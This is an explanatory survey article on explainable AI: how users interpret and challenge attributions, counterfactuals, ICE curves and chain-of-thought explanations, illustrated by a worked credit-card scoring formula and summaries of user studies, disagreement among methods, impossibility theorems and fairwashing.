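# Helping users interpret and challenge AI explanations

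## What does it mean to interpret or challenge an AI explanation?

An AI explanation is information that a person receives about why an AI system produced a particular output. A bank may send a rejected applicant a list of the factors that counted against her. A radiologist may see a scan with the region that most affected the diagnosis highlighted in colour, and a chatbot may write out its working before it answers. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that builds such explanations and studies how people interpret them. The field exists because most modern AI systems are too large to understand by reading them directly. A neural network turns inputs into outputs through millions or billions of numerical weights, and an applicant who could see them all would still not know why the bank turned her down.

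*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) uses "explanation" for the many ways of exchanging information about a model or a decision with the people who have a stake in it. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) calls an explanation an answer to a why-question, which can include facts from outside the model, such as which groups its training data left out. On either definition, interpreting an explanation means working out what follows from it. Challenging one means objecting to the explanation, the reasoning it describes or the decision itself.

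### One applicant, four explanations

Take an invented applicant for a credit card. The lender's system scores her on two facts, the percentage of past bills she paid on time and the number of loans she has open:

score = 60 + 0.5 × (on-time payment rate − 80) − 4 × (open loans − 2)

The population averages are 80% of bills paid on time and two open loans, so a person who is average on both scores 60. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 50. This applicant paid 60% of her bills on time and has five open loans. Her payment rate lowers her score by 10 points and her loans lower it by 12, so she scores 38 and the lender declines her application.

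A formula this short needs no explanation method, since anyone can read it. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) call such models glass-box models and prefer them wherever feasible, leaving explanation methods for the rest. The formula is useful here because a reader can check each explanation against it. Outside the classroom, people can rarely do this. In *Explanation Navigator*, for example, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied how people read explanations of a similar credit decision, scored by a three-layer neural network with six inputs.

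A **feature attribution** gives each input a score for its contribution to one output. Xuan and colleagues computed theirs with SHAP, a widely used method that divides the difference between one person's score and the average score among the inputs. For a formula that only adds up its inputs, each input's attribution is usually its weight times its difference from the average. The applicant's attributions are therefore −10 for payment rate and −12 for open loans, which bring the average score of 60 down to her 38. The −12 means that she scores 12 points lower than she would with the average two loans and the same payment rate. These attributions depend on the comparison group. Against customers who average a 90% payment rate and one loan, and whose average score is therefore 69, her attributions would be −15 and −16, and her score would still be 38.

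A **counterfactual explanation** names a small change to the input that would change the output. The applicant has two obvious ones, since she would score exactly 50 with a payment rate of 84 and the same five loans, or with two loans and the same payment rate. Changing both also works (four loans and a rate of 76, or three loans and 68), so whoever designs the method has to decide which change counts as smallest, and there is no natural way to convert loans into percentage points. Each counterfactual describes what the present system would have done with a slightly different application.

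An **individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve** plots how one person's predicted score changes as one input varies and the rest stay fixed. Her curve for open loans falls 4 points per loan, from 58 with no loans to 38 with the five she has. The curve is a straight line because the formula is linear. A neural network's curve may stay flat for a while and then drop.

A **chain of thought** is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. To get one, the lender would have to use a different system. Suppose it gives her file to a language model, which writes that a 60% payment rate is well below average, that five open loans is a lot, and that the lender should decline. She can safely conclude that the model wrote those steps and then that answer, but not that the steps determined the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*,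 point out that a model generates its account of a decision by the same process as the decision, with no separate access to how that process went. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that the text can leave out factors that affected the answer.

So one refusal yields three explanations, −12, "two loans" and a slope of 4, which are all correct but not interchangeable. Vlases and Morrison (2026) say in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* that each technique answers a structurally different question. An explanation's scope is the set of conclusions it can validly support, but an explanation seldom comes with a statement of its scope. The figure −12, for example, does not by itself show the comparison group. Mittelstadt and colleagues argued in 2019 that people who receive a simplified local model must know where it is reliable and where it breaks down, or it will be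 incomprehensible at best and misleading at worst. The people Xuan and colleagues interviewed mostly read correctly what an explanation showed, but made mistakes when they wanted information it did not contain.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and understanding

Now suppose the bank's letter gives her low income as the reason for the refusal. Most people would accept that as a reason to refuse credit, but the formula doesn't use income. The letter's explanation has plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, but lacks faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what drove the output. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Attributions of −10 and −12 match the formula exactly, but a reader who thinks missed payments matter far more than the number of loans may find them hard to believe.

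The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility is usually credited to a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts their view that an explanation can have either property without the other, and that faithfulness comes in degrees. A letter that mentioned only the applicant's loans would be less faithful than the full pair of attributions but much more faithful than the letter about income. Plausibility also varies, depending on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots its flawed reasoning.

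Anyone can test the income letter by comparing it with the formula. Nobody can do that with a large neural network, so researchers rely on indirect tests. They scramble the model's weights and see whether the explanation changes, as it should, or they delete the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and Moshkovitz and colleagues add that a method can pass some of them and fail others. So when a paper calls an explanation faithful, it helps to know which test the explanation passed.

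A faithful explanation can still fail to help its reader understand. Xuan and colleagues distinguish between understanding an explanation, understanding the model behind it, and relying on the model's output appropriately. The applicant understands the explanation if she knows that −12 compares her with someone who has two loans. She understands the model if she can predict its output for somebody else, a test researchers call forward simulation. For example, she could predict that a person with a payment rate of 90 and three loans would score 61. Even if she understood her attributions perfectly, they would not be enough for her to pass this test, because they include neither the averages nor how much each loan lowers the score.

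Appropriate reliance means following the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is more the loan officer's concern, since he can overrule the output. He may know the formula by heart and still accept a wrong refusal because he never checked that the five loans exist, while a colleague who has never seen the formula may catch the mistake with one phone call. Moshkovitz and colleagues allow that an explanation may not need to be faithful if the user's only goal is to know whether to rely on a given output. A study that measures reliance therefore does not measure whether anyone understood the explanation. Xuan and colleagues complain that much of the research on users measures reliance or tests knowledge of the model without examining how users interpret the explanation itself.

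*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) describes a philosophical dispute over whether an explanation must be true to give understanding, without taking a side. The traditional view is that it must. Other philosophers hold that a distorted or even false account can sometimes give understanding, and a middle group accepts explanations with some false parts. If a clerk tells the applicant that each loan lowers her score by "about five points", and that figure is wrong, she may still understand her position better than she did from the letter. Whether she counts as having understood depends on which view one holds, so the designer of a comprehension test has to choose one.

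### Three targets for a challenge

An applicant who says "that explanation is wrong" could mean any of three things, and each can be true while the other two are false.

She may mean that the explanation misdescribes the model. The letter about income is open to this objection even if her income is low, low income is a fair reason to refuse a card, and she would have defaulted. In that case, the reason and the refusal are both sound, but the letter doesn't describe the system that turned her down.

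She may mean that the stated reasoning is bad. This time the letter is accurate, and every open loan above the average does take 4 points off, whatever its size. A furniture loan with one payment left lowers her score as much as a mortgage. She can fairly call that a crude way to judge a borrower, even though she would have defaulted in this case too. Longo and colleagues have this kind of objection in mind when they write that the path from inputs to outputs can be logically correct and still be legally or ethically disputable.

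Or she may mean that the decision is wrong because she would have paid every bill, even though the letter is accurate and the rule is sensible for most borrowers. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two senses of "wrong". A decision is normatively correct if it fits the fact the lender cares about, which is whether she would repay. It is epistemically correct if it applies the lender's chosen risk threshold to her true probability of repaying, given her true data. The lender actually used an estimated probability and whatever data it had on file. Refusing someone who would have repaid is normatively incorrect but may be epistemically correct, since any threshold excludes some people who would repay.

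An error in the file makes a stronger case. Suppose she closed three of the five loans last year, but the lender never updated its records. With two loans, she would score 50 and get the card. If the formula estimates risk well, the refusal was epistemically incorrect, even though the −12 is still faithful to how the system treated the data it had. Freiesleben and colleagues note that she could also dispute the lender's standards, for instance by arguing that a cut-off of 50 is too cautious, but they leave such disputes out of their analysis.

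Much of the literature on failed explanations concerns mismatches of this sort. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe a wrong prediction that comes with a faithful account of the reasoning behind it. Longo and colleagues describe correct advice that users reject because the explanation is poor, and wrong advice that they accept because the explanation is persuasive. It matters which target she picks, because success against one does little for the others. If she proves that the income letter is unfaithful, the bank owes her a better letter, but she still has no card. If she persuades the bank to weigh loans by size, it may still refuse her under the new rule. Contestability, the ability to have an output reviewed and, if warranted, reversed, concerns the decision, whereas recourse means advising her on what to change, on the assumption that the refusal was correct. The evidence she needs also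 differs. Showing that an explanation misdescribes the model usually requires running the model, which she cannot do, but she can prove with a few bank statements that she closed three loans.

### The open problem

No general framework yet connects these pieces to let a designer determine what a given explanation supports, whether a reader has read too much or too little into it, and what an objection has to establish. Researchers have been asking for parts of such a framework for some time. In 2019, Mittelstadt and colleagues called for interactive methods that would make decisions easier to contest. Longo and colleagues list 27 open problems in their manifesto, including the need for a useful account of understanding and for criteria for when an explanation is incorrect. They also argue that explanations are not enough without accountable systems of contestability. Freiesleben and colleagues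 blame the neglect of contestability mainly on the lack of formal definitions. Vlases and Morrison argue that users can't be relied on to choose the technique that answers their question, but their argument is theoretical, and they call for studies to test it.

The newest of these agendas, by Moshkovitz and colleagues, reviews 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method, 11% gave any formal definition of their goal, and 11% included a user study. The figures are rough because a language model did the counting, and it agreed with the researchers on 88% of the 25 answers they checked. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44.1% had not known how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same share had struggled to explain the results to end users. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude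 that researchers should settle the field's definitions and tests before building many more methods. They acknowledge that deep learning also did well before its theory was well developed, but argue that it had benchmark scores that kept improving, and that explainability has no comparable sign of progress.

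## How do people misread an explanation that is accurate?

People usually read an explanation to find something out, and the explanation may not show it. The refused card applicant mostly wants to know what to do next. Suppose the lender sends her only the attributions, −10 for payment rate and −12 for open loans. They are accurate, but they don't show what would happen if she changed her payment rate or her number of open loans. She will probably guess, based on what she thinks the minus signs mean.

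Xuan and colleagues call explanations that lead to this kind of guessing **leaky explanations**. They adapt the term from software development, where a leaky abstraction is a simplified interface that works until its user needs to know the underlying details. Every explanation leaves out some details of how the method produced it, such as the averages behind the applicant's attributions. It leaks when a reader needs one of those details to know whether a conclusion follows. An explanation can therefore be sound for one question and leaky for another. The applicant can safely use the figure −12 to see how much having five loans, rather than the average two, counted against her, but the figure leaks when she asks whether a sixth loan would help.

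### The interview study

The idea comes from interviews with nine adults who had applied for a credit card before and had no formal training in machine learning. Each interview lasted 70 to 90 minutes and concerned an applicant called Alex, to whom the neural network had given a score of 31. The participants saw Alex's attributions, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves, one at a time. After two minutes with each, they answered four questions using that explanation alone and described how they reached each answer. No single explanation contained the answers to all four. For each question, the table shows which explanations contained the answer and, for those that did not, how many of the nine participants inferred one from a false assumption.

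| Question | Attributions | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three inputs had the biggest impact? | can answer | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Did this input raise or lower the score? | can answer | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Would increasing this input raise or lower the score? | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | can answer |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 of 9 | can answer | can answer |

Xuan and colleagues write that participants rarely concluded that information was missing when an explanation didn't contain the answer. The counts are less lopsided than "rarely" suggests. Nine people each faced seven unanswerable combinations, and they made false assumptions in 34 of those 63 cases. The published table doesn't show what happened in the other 29.

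### Misreading the card refusal

Four participants used the sign and size of an attribution to predict what would happen if the input changed. One said of three inputs with negative attributions that "their values were low and we need to increase them". If the card applicant reads the −12 for her loans this way, she will decide that she has too few and take out a sixth, which would lower her score from 38 to 34. Her payment rate also has a negative attribution, but raising it from 60% to 70% would increase her score to 43. The minus signs don't show which input she should raise and which she should lower.

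Common sense would stop most people from borrowing more after a refusal like hers, but it doesn't help when they can't guess an input's effect. With a neural network, there may be no right direction to change an input. One participant described Alex's number of loans as being at the peak of its ICE curve, where either increasing or decreasing it lowers the score.

Suppose the lender sends her only a counterfactual, that she would have scored 50 with a payment rate of 84%. Seven participants assumed that the inputs in the smallest change had mattered most. If she assumes the same, she will blame her late payments for the refusal, although her loans took off 12 points and her payment rate only 10. If the lender had instead sent the equally correct counterfactual with two loans, she would have blamed the loans.

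Four participants also assumed that if an input has to rise, it must have been lowering the score, which isn't always true. Under the card formula, someone with a payment rate of 90% and six loans scores 49, and would score 50 with a rate of 92%. Her payment rate has to rise for the score to reach 50, but it was already adding 5 points.

All nine participants ranked the inputs by the slope or shape of their ICE curves. One decided that payment history had mattered most to Alex's score because it had "the steepest curve". By that rule, the card applicant's loans seem to matter more than her payment rate, because each loan is worth 4 points and each percentage point of payment rate is worth half a point. But if the designer measures payment rate in steps of ten percentage points, each step is worth 5 points and the ranking reverses, even though her file and the formula are unchanged. Slope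 also differs from contribution, whatever the units. Someone with exactly two loans has a loan curve as steep as hers but a loan attribution of 0.

Six participants used the current point on a curve to judge whether the input had helped or hurt. At five loans, the card applicant's curve is at 38. To get −12, she would have to know that the average person has two loans and subtract her curve's value there, which is 50.

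The participants also had to predict a second applicant's score from Alex's explanations, and all nine assumed that Alex's curves applied to other people. That assumption would be correct under the card formula, because each loan takes 4 points off everyone's score. If the lender instead counted loans only against people with payment rates below 70%, the applicant's curve would slope down, but the curve of a neighbour with a 90% rate would stay flat.

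Xuan and colleagues also accept the assumption that the effects of changing several inputs can be added up. All nine did this to find a way for Alex to reach 50. Adding works for the card formula, but in a neural network the effect of one change can depend on another, so the total may be wrong.

### Adding a dashboard and a chatbot

People who guess because an explanation leaves something out may still overlook the missing information when they are given it. In the second stage of the interviews, participants saw all three explanations on a dashboard, which contained the answers to all four questions. They answered the questions again and said which explanation they had used. Often they settled on one explanation that they found intuitive and used it for every question. They treated the other explanations as confirmation when those seemed to agree with it, and otherwise tended to ignore them.

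One participant had ranked the inputs from the ICE curves. The attributions seemed to match that ranking, and the participant took this as proof that the ICE reading was valid. The card applicant could easily make the same mistake. With payment rate measured in single percentage points, loans rank first by both slope and attribution, but they rank first by slope only because of the units. Another participant could not make sense of the increases and decreases in the attributions and relied on the ICE curves alone.

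In the last stage, each participant chose one explanation and asked a chatbot about the system. A language model interpreted each question and picked a suitable explanation method, but ordinary code ran it, so the model didn't generate the figures. The participants then said again which of the four questions their chosen explanation could answer. The chatbot made the right information easier to get, but participants often kept their false beliefs. One participant found it "very confusing" that the ranking of inputs for all applicants differed from the ranking for Alex. Another read Alex's attributions and still thought the inputs in the counterfactual were the important ones.

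Neither the dashboard nor the chatbot showed what was wrong with the original inference. Someone who believes that slopes measure importance can look up a correct ranking and keep that belief. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, describes similar behaviour in learners. Their wrong beliefs support one another and so resist change, and they protect those beliefs with arguments that psychologists call knowledge shields.

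Xuan and colleagues stopped after nine interviews because the later ones added no substantively new patterns. Nine interviews are enough to find kinds of mistakes but not to estimate how common they are. Every participant saw the dashboard before the chatbot, and there was no comparison group, so the study can't show which worked better.

### Earlier findings

Researchers had found similar problems before, including among experts. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists and other machine-learning practitioners a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each participant had either SHAP or a glass-box model that plots each input's effect separately. The researchers had deliberately introduced flaws into the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average,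 which is a common way to fill in missing values. The model's predictions then spiked at 38.

The plots showed this spike accurately, but only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One of the others wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This participant drew a conclusion about income from a plot that supported one about the model. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems in the test but rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

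Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis in the explanation of a single prediction, and 54.6% didn't understand it at all. Many of them thought the score was the model's prediction. People who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. For about half of the respondents, the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident than the other respondents that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and no less willing to deploy it.

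*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) examines how well people without technical training think they understand an AI system. Psychologists had already documented the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand things like bicycles and tides until they have to explain them. To test whether SHAP attributions produce this illusion, the researchers showed people 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet, with colours showing how much each fact raised or lowered the predicted risk of default. The system was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Because its inputs can interact, the attributions for 16 borrowers don't determine how it would treat another borrower.

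In the online group of 107 people, the average self-rating of understanding rose from 4.33 to 4.75 out of 7 after they received the attributions. It barely changed while they wrote down how they thought the system worked and took an eight-question test, in which they mostly had to predict the system's output. It fell to 3.64 after they saw their results. They had answered an average of 2.66 questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Another 40 people, who took part with a moderator present, averaged 2.85 correct answers.

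Unsurprisingly, people rate their understanding lower after a bad test result. The original experiments on the illusion found that having to explain something was enough to lower the rating. In Chromik and colleagues' study, the moderated group's average fell from 4.60 to 3.95 after the writing task, but the drop online was not significant. The study also tested no one without attributions. It is good evidence that people were overconfident, but weaker evidence that the attributions made them so, since the online group already rated its understanding at 4.33 without any.

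Interview questions such as "Which three features had the biggest impact?" may encourage people to guess, because they imply that there is an answer to find. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by letting people answer "cannot infer". Its 200 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, judged statements about models that predicted disease risk. The models were simple enough to read directly, so the researchers could be certain the explanations were faithful. For each of four types of explanation, participants judged one statement that the explanation settled and one that it didn't. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but people chose it less than twice on average.

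| Type of explanation | Correct when the explanation settled the statement |
|---|---|
| Plot of how the prediction changes with two inputs | 85% |
| Ranking of inputs by overall importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model's own structure | 50% |

Counterfactuals had the best result on statements that the explanation didn't settle, at 39%. People who did well on the settled statements were not significantly better at recognising the unsettled ones. When the explanation was an importance ranking or the model's structure, people who misread it were more confident than those who saw that it didn't settle the statement.

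The data only partly support Xuan and colleagues' conclusion in that study that the easier an explanation is to understand, the more it misleads. People recognised the limits of counterfactuals, which they found harder to understand, more often than those of the rankings and plots. But they also found the model's structure hard to understand, and they were not significantly better at recognising its limits than those of the easy explanations. People also judged different statements for each type of explanation, and some statements may simply have been harder to judge.

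Later work mostly agrees with these findings. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, reports that AI novices benefit less from explanations than experts do and are more prone to illusory satisfaction. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) examined systems that answer questions about images and explain their answers in ordinary language. Even in a simple case, people struggled to work out from the explanations what the system could and couldn't do. That supports the finding on false understanding more directly than it supports those on misread attributions and curves.

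### Whether the fault lies with the reader or the explanation

Some researchers attribute misreading to the reader's biases. Chromik and colleagues suggest that attributions could create an illusion of understanding in two ways. People may generalize from a few remembered cases, or they may think that knowing which inputs the system uses means knowing how it combines them. Xuan and colleagues (2023) suggest that confirmation bias leads people to assume that an input shown to affect a prediction must be the most important one.

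The same nine people made different mistakes with different explanations. All nine knew how to rank inputs from attributions, yet seven ranked them wrongly from the counterfactual and all nine did so from the ICE curves. Biases could explain why people were so confident and why they took agreement between explanations as proof, but they can't explain why the same readers' mistakes varied, so the explanations must have caused some of that variation.

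Xuan and colleagues cite two other accounts of misunderstanding. Jacovi and colleagues trace it to missing parts of the story that an explanation tells, and Bove and colleagues distinguish failures of the system from failures of the user. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) offers a more practical typology of four ways in which developers' explanations for patients and nurses failed. The researchers judged 88% of the developers' solutions likely to be inscrutable to people without machine-learning expertise. They classed only 7% of the explanations of individual decisions, and 12% of those of the whole system, as inscrutable or technically incorrect. These figures are the researchers' judgements, not the results of tests with patients. Inscrutability is also a different problem from the one in the interviews, because a patient who can't follow an explanation may notice, while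 the people interviewed thought they had understood.

The dashboard contained every missing answer but didn't solve the problem, which suggests that omissions weren't the only cause. Someone could still blame the explanation for leaving out how each method works. The study by Kaur and colleagues is some evidence against this, because participants had a tutorial on the tool and its plots, with some of the mathematics, and most still couldn't describe the score axis. However, it's unclear how much of the tutorial they had absorbed, and a tutorial can't anticipate every conclusion a reader might draw.

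Xuan and colleagues argue that misreading comes from the interaction between what the explanation doesn't show, what the reader wants to know and what the reader assumes. This account fits the evidence best so far. It explains why people could read the same attributions correctly for one question but wrongly for the next, and why the right answer alone didn't correct them. It also fits the team's later experiment with 316 people, in which a chatbot that pointed out the relevant limits reduced the mistakes.

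However, the account doesn't predict which assumption a reader will make. All nine participants ranked inputs by their curves, but only four used attributions to predict the effect of a change, and leakiness alone can't explain the difference. Which assumption a reader makes probably depends on what they already believe, so readers' biases still help explain the misreadings. The evidence for the assumptions is also indirect, because the participants described their reasoning after answering, and people asked to justify an answer may give reasons they didn't use to reach it.

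## Can a user tell when an explanation is wrong?

The misreadings described so far all involved accurate explanations. An explanation can also be wrong, and then even a user who reads it carefully is reasoning from false information. To catch the error, she needs something to compare the explanation with, but a neural network has no short formula like the card lender's.

Most methods for explaining such networks are approximate. LIME tries slight variations of a case and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP usually samples combinations of inputs because there are too many to try all of them, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) points out that running it twice with different random numbers can produce different lists of important inputs. Knowing the true importance of each input would show which list is right, but *The Disagreement Problem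 in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) notes that this is typically unavailable in real applications. One well-known test requires retraining the model with and without the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, and nobody outside the company can do that.

### When methods disagree

A user who can't inspect the model might ask for a second explanation. But different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same output, and there is little evidence about which of them, if any, to trust. Krishna and colleagues call this the **disagreement problem**.

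Methods can disagree even about the card formula. The table adds two simple ones to the applicant's SHAP attributions.

| Method | What it calculates | Payment rate | Open loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in score per percentage point or loan | +0.5 | −4 |
| Gradient × Input | That change times her own value | +30 | −20 |
| SHAP | Difference from the average applicant | −10 | −12 |

Gradient × Input ranks her payment rate first, while the other two rank her loans first. SHAP also counts her payment rate against her, while Gradient × Input counts it in her favour. All the figures are correct. Gradient × Input in effect compares her with someone who never pays on time and has no loans, who would score 28, so her rate of 60% looks good by comparison. A disagreement therefore doesn't prove either explanation is wrong. With a neural network, it could come from different comparisons,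 poor approximation or both, and the user can't tell which.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists judged agreement by whether two explanations had the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same signs. All but one thought the numerical scores weren't comparable across methods.

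The researchers then measured agreement among six methods in the same terms. By their measures, SHAP and Gradient × Input agree completely on which two inputs matter to the card applicant, on half of the signs and on none of the ranks. On real data the results varied widely:

- For a neural network that predicted criminal risk from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced opposing rankings (a negative correlation) for multiple defendants.
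- For a network that classified news articles, most pairs gave fewer than 10% of the top 11 words the same rank.
- For images, LIME and a version of SHAP had 95% of their top regions in common. But two methods that score individual pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, produced rankings with a correlation of 0.001, which is practically no relation at all.

Disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for simpler models, so it tends to be worst for the models people most need explanation methods to understand.

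Professionals had no good way to settle these conflicts, and a rejected applicant is unlikely to do better. In a further study, about two dozen researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations, and in 68% of their answers they said the pair mostly or completely disagreed. When asked how they resolved such disagreements, in 86% of responses they gave an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no rule.

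*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods of explaining them agree. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement is reassuring only if the methods agree because they are accurate, and they could instead share a fault.

Some of the instability is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose the lender also records total debt, which tends to rise with the number of loans. Two equally accurate models could then rely on different inputs, one mostly on debt and the other mostly on the number of loans. If the lender replaces one model with the other, the ranking has to change to stay faithful. Leaving the two inputs unranked would avoid the change but make the ranking incomplete. An applicant might therefore get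 a different main reason after a routine update, even if each reason was faithful to the model in use at the time.

### The impossibility theorems

A user might instead check whether the model behaves as the explanation suggests. If open loans have a large negative attribution, one more loan should presumably lower the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference is unreliable for a class of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

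The methods in this class are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between a person's score and the average score, as −10 and −12 do for the applicant. They are also linear, meaning that if a model only adds up separate effects, each input gets the attribution it would have on its own. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any of a fairly rich set of functions, including those made of straight segments with bends. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Finally, some of the comparison group must lie outside the small range of values the user is asking about.

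For a small example, suppose a lender scores people only on open loans and compares everyone with a customer who has two. Completeness then makes the attribution equal to the applicant's score minus that customer's score. Here are three systems the lender might have:

| Open loans | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Attribution at five loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50 | 46 | 42 | 38 | 34 | −12 |
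| System B | 50 | 30 | 34 | 38 | 42 | −12 |
| System C | 38 | 46 | 42 | 38 | 34 | 0 |

An applicant with five loans gets an attribution of −12 from both A and B, but a sixth loan would lower her score by 4 points under A and raise it by 4 under B. System C treats her exactly as A does between three and six loans, yet its attribution of 0 makes it seem that loans don't matter.

The general result applies to anyone who uses attributions alone to work out whether raising an input would raise or lower the score. The success rate they can guarantee across all models where the score rises, plus the rate they can guarantee across all models where it falls, can't exceed 100%. Tossing a coin gives 50% for each, so no way of reading the attributions guarantees anything better than guessing. The same limit applies to working out whether an input has any effect nearby. So the four people in Xuan and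 colleagues' interviews who read the sign of an attribution as advice on which way to change an input were trying to do something no reader could do reliably.

This is a worst-case result, and system B is an odd way to score borrowers, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found problems in less contrived cases. They show that for a very simple family of curves, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time on average. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval, and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, including LIME and the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better on images. The experiments covered only neural networks, most of them small, so the results may not hold for every model a lender might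 use.

The theorems still allow some conclusions about a model's behaviour. All of these methods recover the behaviour of a linear model, like the card formula, provided the reader knows what the figures mean. The gradient correctly describes the effect of a tiny change. For larger changes, one can run the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which is how an ICE curve works for a single input. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if there is a known limit on how fast a model's output can change, about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether it is sensitive to small changes in ten inputs. The test would raise no false alarms and catch over 90% of sensitive models. A lender can run this test on its own model, but an applicant usually can't run the model at all.

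Even given the theorems, the −12 is the correct difference from a customer with two loans. But this makes a false attribution hard to expose. If the applicant takes out a sixth loan and her score rises, she hasn't shown that the −12 was wrong, because it is correct under system B.

### Explanations chosen to look acceptable

If several explanations of one decision are technically correct, the company providing them can pick the one it likes best. The card lender might prefer to blame late payments rather than draw attention to how heavily it penalizes loans. It could compare the applicant with customers who average an 80% payment rate and four loans, and whose average score is therefore 52. Her attributions would then be −10 for payment rate and only −4 for loans, and adding them to 52 would still give her score of 38.

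Martens and colleagues describe a worse case. A bank tells a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had earned more, stayed longer in her job and borrowed less. It deliberately doesn't tell her that it would also have approved the loan if she had been a man. The bank's statement is true, so checking it would not reveal the discrimination. A provider can also shape an explanation by fitting a simpler, more respectable model to the system's outputs and explaining that model instead. Martens and colleagues call this kind of misuse fairwashing. The card applicant's letter about low income could have come from such a model.

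To challenge a selective explanation, the woman would have to show what it leaves out, not just look for a mistake in it. For that she needs the other explanations or access to the model, and the bank controls both. Even an honest provider has to choose a comparison group and a method, so an odd choice doesn't prove bad faith. Martens and colleagues observe that users currently have to assess the quality of explanations themselves. They favour shifting that burden to developers, who would have to disclose the risks to regulators in advance.

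### Experiments with wrong explanations

Several teams have tested how people respond to deliberately wrong explanations. They usually count an explanation as wrong if it doesn't fit the AI's answer, which is a narrower definition than unfaithfulness. For example, an explanation might mention a grey head when the AI has named a bird species without one, and a birdwatcher could catch that error. An explanation that described the species accurately but misdescribed how the network had recognized it would count as correct. These experiments therefore probably overstate how well people would detect an unfaithful explanation.

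*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 136 people identifying birds. The participants took a bird identification test, and the researchers classed 83 of them as experts and 53 as non-experts. Each participant identified 12 birds, first alone and then with the AI's answer and an explanation, which was either a short description or three similar photographs. The AI was right about six of the birds and wrong about the other six, and half of its explanations in each group were wrong.

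Non-experts using the AI were 49% accurate when its descriptions were correct and 43% accurate when they were wrong. With photographs, their accuracy fell from 49% to 37%. Experts were significantly more accurate than non-experts whether the explanations were right or wrong, and they outperformed the AI alone even when the explanations were wrong. Using "definitely" or "might be" in an explanation made no significant difference.

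However, correct explanations could mislead the experts. When they had identified a bird correctly and the AI then gave a wrong answer, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the photographs were wrong but only 29% if the photographs matched the AI's answer. They seem to have treated a good explanation as evidence for the answer. Wrong photographs did harm when the AI was right, because they made non-experts who had started with a wrong answer 26 percentage points less likely to switch to the AI's correct one. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found the same pattern in a clinical setting. Explanations full of incorrect information hurt performance when the AI was right, and correct explanations led people to agree with the AI when it was wrong.

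*Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) tested what people learn from wrong explanations. It asked 160 people without specialist training to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. One group worked alone, and three groups had help from a language model whose answers were always right. When the model's explanations were wrong, they emphasized features that didn't belong to the style it had named. Afterwards, everyone classified six more buildings without help and described each style in their own words.

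| Group (40 people each) | Correct during the task | Correct afterwards, without help | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

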